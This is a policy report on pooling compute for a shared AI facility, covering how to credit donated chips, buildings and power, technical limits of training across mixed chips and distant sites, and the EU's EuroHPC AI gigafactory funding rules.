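Epoch AI estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, the same performance costs a third less after one year. The growth was uneven, at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Chips delivered a year late may therefore lose very little of their value or about half of it, depending on when the next generation arrives.

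These figures rest on peak speeds from specification sheets, which can differ a lot from performance on a particular job. They also describe what new money can buy, and an existing chip's price may fall more slowly. Epoch AI's own estimates for the H100 are $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of only 13%.

Accountants spread a chip's cost over its expected service life. Large technology companies mostly use five or six years, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*. Dr. Web's *Die KI-Bilanzlüge* reports that Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years in 2025, while Amazon cut its from six years to five. The investor Michael Burry argues that these estimates are too long for chips with a product cycle of two to three years, and estimates that the industry will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler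 depreciation*, is not persuaded that the companies' estimates are unreasonable.

The members of a shared facility would have the same argument about second-hand chips. Under straight-line depreciation, a two-year-old chip keeps 67% of its price if its life is six years and 33% if its life is three, so the assumed life alone can double a member's credit. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that old chips that still work don't prove that the accounting is right. A working chip can still cost more to power and house than its output is worth.

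Rents in 2026 have mostly supported the longer depreciation lives. SemiAnalysis found that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for AI services was growing quickly, and a memory shortage made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters. Digital Citizen (2026) put the H100 at nearly $3 an hour by August. In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing rents for every chip model 9% to 143% above the level implied by six-year straight-line depreciation.

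The sources disagree about how much B200 rents rose. Andreessen Horowitz's figures show a 120% increase between January and October, but Digital Citizen's show only 10–20% by August. At the August rents, a B200 cost about twice as much as an H100, although the gigafactory tender gives it a benchmark score of 3.20. If the members credited chips by that score, a B200 would earn far more credit relative to an H100 than renters were paying for it.

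IBTimes UK reports that contract prices for the newer B300 and GB300 chips then fell by 10% in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, relaying a report by The Information, quotes an executive who saw multi-year rents for some advanced chips fall by 30–40% within weeks. But World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that the main rental indices had stayed fairly stable. Brokers may have seen a few firms selling surplus capacity rather than a general fall in demand. Either way, two members that delivered identical chips a few weeks apart could have received quite different credits.

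### A worked example with three members

Suppose three members agree to contribute on the day their facility opens. A pays €300 million in cash on time. B promises chips with a list price of €300 million but delivers them a year late. C transfers a building outright and supplies 20 megawatts of power for ten years.

Every other number in this example is an assumption:

- C's building has a list price of €160 million, and the facility could have obtained an equivalent for €120 million.
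- The published price of electricity is €80 per megawatt-hour, and the facility could have signed a long-term contract at €60.
- Money a year from now is worth 5% less than money today, which gives a discount factor of 1/1.05 per year.
- On the first price path, chips follow the 49% trend, so B's chips would cost €300 million / 1.49 ≈ €201 million to replace after a year.
- On the second path, scarcity raises their price by 35% to €405 million.

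C's power is 20 × 8,760 × 10 ≈ 1.75 million megawatt-hours. It is worth €140 million at the published price, which brings C's list-price contribution to €300 million and gives each member a one-third share.

At replacement prices, the electricity costs €10.5 million a year. Ten such payments are worth €81 million after discounting, which brings C's total to €201 million. B's chips are worth €201 million / 1.05 ≈ €192 million on the first path and €405 million / 1.05 ≈ €386 million on the second.

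| Basis and price path | A: cash | B: late chips | C: building and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| List price, either path | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Replacement price, chips become cheaper | 43% | 28% | 29% |
| Replacement price, chips become scarce | 34% | 43% | 23% |

At list prices, B's delay doesn't change the value of its contribution. At replacement prices, the delay lowers that value on the first path but raises it on the second, where B becomes the largest contributor by delivering late in the middle of a shortage, even though that is when the other members most needed the chips.

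The members can fix this by crediting the chips at their price on the day they were due or the day the facility accepts them, whichever is lower. On the scarcity path, B's credit then falls to €300 million / 1.05 ≈ €286 million, and its share to 36%. This rule still doesn't penalize B for the computing the facility lost during the year, so the members may want to deduct that separately.

C can also reasonably complain that it loses a third of its credit on either path, although it delivered everything on time, because the facility could have found a cheaper building and cheaper power elsewhere. If the project chose C's site because no other could connect 20 megawatts in time, there was no cheaper alternative and C deserves more credit.

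### Countries, currencies, tax and land

ITER's fixed credits avoid disputes over national price differences, but they suit a custom-made reactor component better than a chip, which has an international market price that may change a lot within a year.

Electricity and construction do need a common reference. The earlier estimates for American data centres use prices of 8.34 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a year of power for a 100-megawatt load would cost $73 million to $131 million. If the members credited each host at its local price, a country with expensive electricity would get more credit for supplying the same amount. They could instead use one reference price per megawatt-hour for every host, and add a premium only for something the facility needs, such as an early grid connection.

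Exchange rates can change the members' shares even when their contributions stay the same. If B buys its chips in dollars and the euro falls by 10%, the same chips cost €333 million instead of €300 million. To prevent this, the members could convert all pledges at an average rate from the months before they sign and keep that rate for calculating credit.

Tax is simpler, because a government that pays value added tax on its own gift gets the money back through its treasury. With a 20% tax, €300 million of chips would appear in a ministry's accounts as €360 million, but the extra €60 million would cost the government nothing. EuroHPC JU counts both EU and national purchases without value added tax. The members could apply the same rule to all gifts, and give the host no credit for exempting the facility from taxes.

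Donated land is harder to value, since a field with a strong grid connection may be worth far more to a data centre than to a farmer. If the host keeps the title, it has only lent the land, so its contribution is better measured by a yearly rent than by the sale price. At an assumed 4% a year, land worth €20 million would earn €0.8 million of credit annually. The same applies to a building that will return to the host after ten years. If C in the example had kept ownership, it should have received credit only for the years of use, because it would still own a valuable building afterwards.

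### Paying to run and replace donated hardware

The facility must also pay for a donated chip's power, space and repairs. Suppose the members value an H100-equivalent hour at €2. An old chip with a score of 0.4 then produces €0.80 of computing an hour, and if it costs €0.60 an hour to run, the gift is worth €0.20 an hour. A new chip with a score of 3.44 produces €6.88 and is worth €5.38 after running costs of €1.50. The new chip is less than nine times as fast but should receive about 27 times the credit. The managers should be free to refuse a chip if it costs more to run than its output is worth.

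Credit should also expire when the hardware does. If B received a permanent share for chips that lasted five years, the other members would pay for the replacements while B kept its share. The same rule has to apply to cash that the facility spends on chips, or A would keep its full credit long after its own chips were obsolete. A simple method is to reduce both credits in equal yearly steps over an agreed lifespan for the chips, and let members restore them by contributing to the next generation of chips.

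### A workable procedure

Before pledging anything, the members could agree on a *price book* that lists the credit for each type of contribution, such as an H100-equivalent of training capacity or a megawatt-hour of electricity. It would state the currency, exclude tax and set out the service life and running costs of each item. For rental prices, the book could use an outside index that combines several sources, so that no member can choose its own. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices.

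The managers could update the chip prices every quarter and the building prices less often. They can check the prices against what members offer. If every member wants to give storage and nobody wants to pay cash, the credit for storage is probably too high.

An independent reviewer should check the value of large gifts, because the giver wants a high value and the other members want a low one. The reviewer could ask suppliers for quotes and test the equipment with the facility's software. A deadline for the decision, perhaps 60 days, would prevent a dispute over value from delaying the work. For unusual items such as land, the members could average two independent valuations and get a third if the first two differ by more than an agreed amount.

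Members should receive credit only when the facility accepts a working contribution. EuroHPC JU similarly starts payments to a gigafactory only after a technical audit is accepted. Power and staff arrive gradually, so the members could add credit each year for what the host or employer delivered. C would then earn its electricity credit over ten years rather than on opening day, and would lose part of it after a long power cut.

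Finally, every member should pay a minimum share of its contribution in cash. Running costs make up roughly a tenth of the yearly cost of a large AI site, and a central reserve for late or faulty deliveries might need another tenth. A minimum of 20%, twice the proportion ITER's members agreed for construction, would cover both. Smaller members with good equipment may find this hard, so they could pay in instalments. The facility would also need cash for its next chips, so the minimum should rise if few members can promise to supply those in kind.

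## Making contributed hardware and sites work as one system

A donated server can work badly with other members' servers even when everyone agrees on its value. This matters most when members train a large model, because thousands of chips must then work on the same calculation.

### What a large training run needs

In each *step* of training, the chips process a batch of text, calculate which changes to the model's weights (also called *parameters*) would improve its predictions, and apply them. These changes are called *gradients*. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, took about 235,000 steps to train.

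Engineers can divide this work in several ways. In *data parallelism*, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. In *pipeline parallelism*, each group holds some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. *Tensor parallelism* splits the calculations within a single layer. For large runs, engineers combine these methods and normally give every chip of the same kind an equal amount of work.

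The chips then have to exchange results. Data parallelism requires one exchange of gradients per step, whereas tensor parallelism requires several exchanges in every layer. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the speed of links between chips at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside a server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers in the same data centre. Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server and use the slower links for methods that exchange less.

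The chips also need common software. Every chip runs the same program, and a communication library (NCCL on Nvidia chips) moves results between them. Such a library usually fixes the list of chips when the run starts, so one chip dropping out can stop the whole run.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta has a failure about every 18 minutes at that scale. If all the GPUs stop and restart together, recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) for useful work. Meta instead divides the GPUs into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model, and restarts only the group with the fault, which raises useful time to 80%. The GPUs fill several buildings, and a message between buildings takes 30 times as long as one within a rack, so Meta keeps each group inside one building.

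Meta has these difficulties with a single owner and neighbouring buildings. A shared facility may also have to combine different chips and distant sites.

### Mixing chips of different speeds

Suppose two members contribute equal numbers of chips, but one member's chips are half as fast. The fast group can process 1.0 unit of work an hour and the slow group 0.5. If the software splits every batch equally, the fast group finishes early and waits, so each group averages 0.5 and the total is

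0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 unit an hour.

The fast group could have done that much alone. If the slow group instead gets a third of each batch, both finish together and the total can reach

1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 units an hour.

If two groups of hardware split the work equally and one is less than half as fast as the other, together they take longer than the faster group would alone.

Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, saw the same effect when they trained one small model on several supercomputers. Under an equal split, the faster site was idle for 75% of each working phase. When they gave it more work between exchanges, the idle time fell to 8%. In a longer run, they let each site collect new data whenever it was ready. The American machine Frontier processed 5.5 times as much data as the Dutch machine Snellius, which contributed fewer chips. A fixed division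 negotiated by the members beforehand would probably not have matched that.

### Memory, rounding and software

Engineers have to balance other differences between chips besides speed, including memory. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 100 billion parameters on up to four unnamed types of chip. The fastest had a rated peak speed 1.5 to 2 times that of Nvidia's A100, but only 32 gigabytes of memory. In a group of 256 identical chips, it processed 99.5 tokens (pieces of text) a second. A chip slower than the A100 but with 96 gigabytes processed 136.9, because it didn't have to keep moving data to and from the server's main memory. If members received credit for peak speed, they would earn more for contributing the less productive chip.

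Chips from different manufacturers may also add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and gives slightly different results. Some chips lack the compact number formats that others use. Tang and colleagues trained a smaller model for 300 steps on each type of chip and compared its prediction error with the error on an A100. The average differences were between 0.4% and 1.2%, within their limit of 1.5%. This is reassuring, but 300 steps is a short test for a run that may need hundreds of thousands.

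The software is harder to make compatible. Programs written for Nvidia's chips often depend on Nvidia's libraries, which other manufacturers' chips can't run. *HetCCL* (2026) describes the result as a choice between efficient communication and compatibility between vendors. Tang and colleagues had to write a common layer with more than 300 standard operations, and a communication library that lets different chips write directly to each other's memory. When they sent the data through the servers' ordinary processors instead, each step took 10% longer.

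With this software, mixed chips worked well together. Tang and colleagues gave each stage of the pipeline to one type of chip, which kept the heaviest exchanges among identical chips, and put the chips with the most memory at the start, where the calculation needs the most memory. A system of 768 chips of three types achieved 109% of the combined output of the separate groups, and 1,024 chips of four types achieved 104%. The total can exceed 100% because each type does the part of the work that suits it. In a run with two types of chip, dividing the model's layers evenly made each step take 26% longer.

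However, the best results used a batch three or four times as large as a single group's. With the original batch size, the output was 90% for three types of chip and 77% for four. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* points out that returns from larger batches diminish sharply beyond a certain size. The lower figures are therefore safer for planning when members already use the largest worthwhile batch.

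American national laboratories have avoided much of the difficulty by mixing vendors between sites. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model for chemistry, using more than 1,700 GPUs from Intel, Nvidia and AMD at four supercomputers. Each supercomputer trained a complete copy, so no calculation had to be split between different vendors' chips. The shared model's error on test data fell from 1.39 to 0.37 over eight exchanges, and it did better than any copy trained at one site alone. But the project did not train a model from scratch.

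### Sending a trillion parameters

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link of 1 terabit per second takes 16 seconds to send it once. Gradients stored at the same precision take just as long to send.

At Meta, a normal training step takes about 20 seconds. If *t* is the time for a step, *s* the time for an exchange and *H* the number of steps between exchanges, the share of time that the chips spend computing is

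useful share = H × t / (H × t + s).

The table applies this to a 20-second step, assuming that the chips can't compute during an exchange.

| Link speed | Time to send 2 terabytes | Exchange every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 56% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds | 11% | 93% | 98% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | 1% | 56% | 86% |

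Distance adds a delay that a higher-bandwidth link can't remove. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a round trip over 1,000 kilometres takes 10 milliseconds. That is negligible for data parallelism, which exchanges results once per training step. But the model that Tang and colleagues trained has 96 layers, and tensor parallelism requires two exchanges per layer in each forward pass, or 192 in all. Over 1,000 kilometres, the chips would wait nearly two seconds per pass. Members should therefore keep tensor parallelism at one site.

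### Paying for faster links

The members can solve the data-parallel part of the problem by buying enough fibre. Epoch AI modelled a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run that would train a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Exchanging data between sites would take 0.22 seconds after each five-second step, adding at most five days to a 100-day run.

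The network would cost about $410 million, including $290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches. Epoch AI estimates that the data centres would cost $90 billion to build and their server racks another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 1% to the construction cost.

Epoch AI's price estimate may be optimistic. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying Microsoft alone had signed more than $10 billion of deals with fibre companies to connect its data centres, though those links probably have other uses. Epoch AI also assumes that the builders can lay cable along American highways, whereas a multinational network might need undersea cables and permits from several governments. But even at ten times Epoch AI's price, the network would cost less than 2% of the combined cost of the buildings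 and racks.

Companies have already tried training a single model across several buildings or sites. Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and that Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get the power, because long links add points of failure and make the engineering harder. A shared facility of one gigawatt or less would therefore need a reason other than its size to split across sites, such as a weak grid or several governments that all insist on hosting.

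### Exchanging results less often with DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, needs much less bandwidth. As *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains, each site trains its own copy of the model for H steps before the sites combine their progress. If θ₀ is the shared model at the start of a round and θ₁ to θ_M are the copies at M sites after H steps, the average change is

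Δ = [(θ₀ − θ₁) + … + (θ₀ − θ_M)] / M.

A second, "outer" calculation uses Δ to update the shared model. It usually adds *momentum*, which carries over part of the previous updates. Every site then starts the next round from the new shared model.

Sites that exchange updates once every 100 steps send about a hundredth as much data as sites that exchange at every step. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) reduces the bandwidth further by sending part of the model at a time, computing during the transfer, and storing each number in the update in four bits. It reports similar quality with 400 times less bandwidth than exchanging at every step. At that ratio, a link of 10 gigabits per second could replace one of 4 terabits per second.

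Ordinary DiLoCo still has to wait for its slowest site. Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google removed that wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). A central program collects updates from whichever groups of chips are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue without the failed chips.

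Douillard, Rush and colleagues also tried this on two generations of Google's TPU chips, which ran at different speeds. When every group waited for the slowest, only 84% of the time was useful. With no waiting, that rose to 100%, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text tests and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image tests. Waiting briefly for late groups kept useful time at 100% and brought the scores back to 55.3 and 37.0. However, chips from one manufacturer with common software are an easy case, and the model had only 2 billion parameters.

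Every site also needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per parameter during training, because the chips store gradients and other data besides the weights. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need 16 terabytes, the combined memory of 200 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A site would need many more chips than that to finish training in a reasonable time.

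### What fewer exchanges cost in quality

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them may give a slightly worse model than training with constant exchanges. The evidence on the size of this loss is mixed. In *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's models averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% with conventional training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which DiLoCo sometimes outperformed conventional training and did relatively better as models grew.

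Epoch AI is less favourable and estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. It extrapolates this to thousands of sites, and the same rule gives a rough value for a few. If M equal sites train together, they are worth

M / 1.5^(log₂(M)/3) sites' worth of conventional training.

Two sites training together would be worth about 1.75 single sites, four about 3.1 and eight about 5.3. On this estimate, eight members that train together get far more computing power than any of them would alone, but about a third less than if they had put all their chips in one place.

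Palanciyan and colleagues found a larger loss. They measured *perplexity*, which expresses a model's uncertainty about the next word as a rough number of equally likely options, so lower is better. Their run across Snellius, Frontier and LUMI in Finland, up to 7,400 kilometres apart, reached 34.7, against 28.2 for conventional training at one site. A two-site run reached only 37.5 after 19 hours and 48 minutes, while the conventional run on Snellius took 5 hours and 41 minutes. However, the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and the comparison held the number of steps and batch size fixed, which favours conventional training. They call the benefit of combining sites "operational rather than competitive", since it lets researchers use several small allocations for one run.

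Most of these comparisons cover general text prediction or standard benchmarks. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that there is much less research on how models trained with DiLoCo perform after fine-tuning, which is what most users would notice. A shared facility should test fine-tuned performance at a modest scale before designing its sites around DiLoCo.

### The largest runs across sites

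*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained over ordinary internet connections with participants who could join and leave freely. The table compares this training run with the other recent runs across separate locations.

| Run | Model | Chips and locations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidin and colleagues | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 participants, normally with 8 Nvidia B200s each | Computing for 94.5% of the time |
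| Douillard | 12 billion parameters | Four American regions, with links of 2–5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times faster than conventional exchange |
| Avraham and colleagues | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster |
| Kotevska and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning only | More than 1,700 GPUs at four supercomputers | Better than training at any one site |
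| Palanciyan and colleagues | 0.6 billion parameters | Three supercomputers on two continents | Worse than training at one site |

Covenant-72B's participants computed for 20 minutes at a time, then took 70 seconds to exchange results, which they compressed by a factor of more than 146. The model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but did worse on several tests of everyday reasoning. LLaMA-2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, but it dates from 2023 and is now a very weak baseline.

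The run was also small. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of what Epoch AI's figures imply for xAI's Grok 4. It used about 160 chips, so it is hardly comparable to a run across sites with tens of thousands each. Epoch AI thinks much larger runs over the internet are technically feasible, and a shared facility would have better links and more reliable participants than Lidin and colleagues had. But none of the experiments in the table shows that several large sites can train a frontier model at competitive speed and quality.

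Separate job queues at each site can cause more delay than the network links between them. The project at four supercomputers reserved 64 servers at each for the same period. In a smaller test without reservations, Kotevska and colleagues found that queue waits varied unpredictably and could last longer than the training itself. Members that lend computing time would therefore have to reserve it for the same hours.

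### Serving users and generating training data

Separate sites are much less of a handicap once the model is trained. A site with a complete copy can serve its own users without relying on other sites. The managers need to send each new version only once, which takes 27 minutes for a trillion-parameter model even at 10 gigabits per second. Distant users will barely notice an extra 10 milliseconds of delay. The chips that run a single copy still need fast links to each other, so the managers shouldn't split one copy between countries.

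Some training also resembles serving. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the trainers adjust the model to favour the better ones. Writing the answers can take more computing than adjusting the model, and many sites can do it independently. Epoch AI describes one run, INTELLECT-2, that involved more than 800 machines and used four times as much compute for writing answers as for training.

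The answer-writing sites need regular updates to their copies of the model, but the copies can be a few training steps out of date. In *TensorHub* (2026), the trainers were in one data centre and the answer-writing GPUs in another. At first, each of those GPUs waited 7.8 seconds for new weights. With a better transfer system, only the first two GPUs waited for the long-distance transfer, which took 2.5 seconds, and the others copied the weights locally in 0.45 seconds. A member with an older or smaller machine could therefore contribute to training by writing answers, without slowing the main site.

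### More sites mean more places to leak

Every site that trains with DiLoCo or serves users holds a complete copy of the weights, and a thief needs only one copy. Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a leak in a given year. (The number is invented.) If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among five sites is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

Late deliveries at ITER multiplied in a similar way, but the theft of model weights is permanent, unlike a delay. Each supplier also adds risk because its technicians and software updates may have access to the machines. A facility with chips from three vendors has to check three sets of vendor software.

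Fast links can remove a useful defence, which is the time it takes to copy data out of a site. If a site's managers limit outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying 2 terabytes takes about 44 hours, and someone may notice. The same copy takes 16 seconds over a 1-terabit-per-second link, which sites would need if they exchanged data at every step. Exchanging less data therefore helps security as well as speed, although every site still has a full copy to protect.

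Avraham and colleagues divided the model into seven stages and gave each participant only one, so no participant held a full copy. This is attractive for members that don't trust each other, but results have to cross the internet throughout each step, and the run achieved only 63% of a normal cluster's efficiency. A few governments with a treaty and guarded buildings can probably do better by limiting full copies to the sites that need them.

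Kotevska and colleagues recommend that partners decide who can connect, what data can move and where programs can run. The programs' updates also need protection, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from them. Reviewers can sign programs they have checked, and each site can choose whose signatures to accept. This suits laboratories that want to keep their own security rules, but it might be too slow for a single facility during an attack. The Centre for Future Generations considers close work by in-house teams essential to managing security, and such work is easier to arrange at one or two sites than at ten.

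### Which interfaces to standardise and what one integrator must control

*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) reports that firewalls and software that no single operator controls hinder training across institutions. The members can overcome these obstacles by appointing an *integrator*, an organisation with the authority to make all their contributions work together. The table gives a practical rule for each problem. These rules are judgements based on the experiments above.

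| Problem | What to standardise | What the integrator must control |
|---|---|---|
| Fast chips wait for slow ones | A speed test that uses the facility's own training program | How much work each group gets |
| Chips differ in memory, rounding and software | Number formats, software versions and the communication library, with one type of chip in each group | Acceptance tests, and the right to refuse equipment |
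| Tensor parallelism needs very short links | A minimum size for a training site, large enough for a full copy of the model | Which parts of a job run at which site |
| Distant sites exchange results slowly | Link speeds and the format of updates | How often sites exchange results, and when all of them reserve time |
| Chips fail constantly | Fault reports and the format of saved progress | Restarts, and the removal of faulty machines |
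| One weak site can leak the model | Encryption, logins and signed software | Encryption keys, the list of sites with full copies, and the power to disconnect a site |

Members could still choose their own builders, electricity suppliers and local staff, as long as their sites met the common requirements for power, cooling and security. They could also buy different chips for separate groups of machines if the integrator agreed to support them. But a government that wants the final say over when its machines run or which software they use would be a poor partner for training. It could instead contribute cash to the main site and use its own machines to serve users or generate answers for reinforcement learning.

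## The European supercomputing partnership and its AI gigafactories

EuroHPC is an EU body through which governments buy computers that few of them could afford alone. Its members are the EU itself, the states that choose to take part and several industry associations. It helped pay for JUPITER, one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It also oversees 19 "AI factories", centres that give small companies and start-ups free support.

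Since July 2026, EuroHPC has been looking for consortia to build up to seven AI gigafactories, each three or four times as large as JUPITER. It will promise to buy computing time from whoever builds them instead of buying the machines itself, so public money will cover a much smaller part of the cost.

### How EuroHPC buys a supercomputer

A country or group of countries first offers a site. If EuroHPC's governing board accepts the offer, EuroHPC runs the tender and signs the contract with the manufacturer, and a national computing centre operates the machine. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation & hardware and software maintenance of "NLAIF" AI-optimised supercomputer* (2026) is a recent tender for a Dutch machine that EuroHPC will own. The EU pays up to half the price of the largest machines, and the host and its partners pay the rest. The EU has paid up to 35% for smaller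 machines, such as MeluXina in Luxembourg, and owns them jointly with the host country.

Finland shares LUMI, in the town of Kajaani, with an unusually large group of partners: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Sweden and Switzerland. The budget was a little over €200 million, of which the EU paid half and Finland about €50 million. CSC, the Finnish national computing centre, runs the machine in a former paper mill.

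Each partner's access time follows from its payment:

share of access time = partner's payment / total payments.

The EU has half of LUMI's computing time, which EuroHPC distributes among applicants from across Europe. Finland has about a quarter. Belgium paid about €15 million for between 7% and 8%, Switzerland paid €10 million for about 5%, and Estonia paid €2 million for about 1%. LUMI has nearly 12,000 GPUs, so Estonia's share equals about 120 GPUs running all year, or the whole machine for three and a half days.

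Finland's building and cheap hydroelectric power made its offer attractive, but the shares depend almost entirely on money. This arrangement suits small states, which can buy a small part of a machine they could never host.

EuroHPC's funding model would be hard to extend to a frontier AI facility at the same rates. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets the EU's basic budget for EuroHPC at up to €4.1 billion, which participating states must at least match. The EU would need several times that amount to pay half the price of seven gigafactories.

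Canada joined EuroHPC in October 2026, but it can't host a gigafactory, because the regulation reserves the sites for EU member states. EuroHPC can also award a seal to a national machine and connect it to the EuroHPC network, but only if an EU member state requests this. Canada's planned AI supercomputer would therefore need a separate agreement to join the network. Canadian companies can take part more easily, because EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) lists Canada among the countries whose companies may belong to a gigafactory consortium if an EU-controlled company leads it.

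### What Article 12b requires

Article 12b, which the 2026 regulation added to EuroHPC's rules, divides the cost of a gigafactory among three parties. The EU pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. One or more participating states must pay at least as much as the EU. The consortium, a group of companies and sometimes public bodies, pays for everything else, including the building and all the running costs.

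If the equipment costs €2 billion, the EU can pay up to €340 million and the states must match it, which leaves the consortium to finance the other €1.32 billion. The consortium also has to pay for the building, the electricity and the staff.

The EU can contribute in one of two ways. If it pays for equipment, EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of the machine for at least five years. The consortium may then take over that part but must give the EU further access time worth the equipment's remaining value. Alternatively, the EU can buy computing time in advance, worth up to 17% of the equipment's cost. In both cases, the EU and the states receive access time in proportion to what they pay. The EU must offer its time free of charge to public bodies, to small firms for their own innovation projects and to companies doing EU-funded research.

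A state that lends EuroHPC additional time on its supercomputer, AI factory or gigafactory earns no in-kind credit for it. The time becomes part of the EU's access time and goes mainly to start-ups and small firms. This rule is easy to defend for a machine that the EU helped to buy, because a state could otherwise count the same hardware twice, first when paying for it and again when lending time on it. The rule is harsher on a state that financed its machine alone, which gets the seal and a connection to the European network but no reduction in what it owes. The rule prevents states from claiming credit for idle hours, but it also removes much of their incentive to lend time.

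Equipment suppliers may join a consortium, which creates a conflict of interest. A member that sells chips or network equipment to the consortium could benefit from a high price, even if its partners would prefer a low one. A higher price also raises the maximum public support. If a supplier added €100 million to the bill, the 17% limits would allow the EU and the states to pay €34 million more in total.

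Article 12b therefore requires the contract between EuroHPC and a consortium that includes suppliers to contain "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards", but does not define them. A consortium that includes no suppliers must choose them through a fair and open competition. The regulation is less specific about how a consortium buys from its own members, where the risk of a conflict of interest is greater. EuroHPC may also negotiate framework contracts for AI processors that any of the consortia can use, which would give them an outside price to compare with a member's offer.

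### The tender of July 2026

EuroHPC opened the competition on 30 July 2026 on behalf of itself and 18 EU member states that had signed a joint procurement agreement. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists the 18 states, which include Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Croatia and Sweden, but not the Netherlands or Belgium.

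The tender uses an open procedure. Companies from outside Europe may take part, including those from the United States, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, but Chinese companies may not. The consortium's lead company must be under EU control, and the company hosting the machine must have its legal seat in an EU member state.

Bidders can choose between two sizes, and each project has two phases.

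| | Medium size | Large size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum computing power, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money per project, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Minimum computing power, second phase | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Additional EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
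| Power for computing, second phase | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |

Several states can combine their money to match the EU's. In EuroHPC's example, one state gives €120 million and another €80 million towards a large project. If the states offer more than the EU, they normally reduce their combined contribution to match the EU's. They may pay extra for more computing time, but that money has to comply with EU state aid rules, which limit subsidies to companies.

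Before the call, EuroHPC JU said in its answers to questions that it planned to let each consortium choose between money for equipment and an advance purchase of computing time. The tender offers only the advance purchase. After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to build the first phase. EuroHPC then does a technical audit of the site, after which the public buyers pay in instalments over five years.

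This protects taxpayers if the project fails, because they pay nothing for a machine that never works. But it leaves the consortium to finance the construction. For a large project, the EU and the states would together pay at least €400 million in the first phase, or €80 million a year. If the payments come at the end of each year and the consortium's cost of capital is 8%, the five payments are worth

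€80 million × (1 − 1.08^−5) / 0.08 ≈ €319 million

on the day the site opens. Discounted by another 18 months, they are worth about €285 million when the consortium signs the contract. Before lending against the promise, a bank will want to know what happens if the site opens late.

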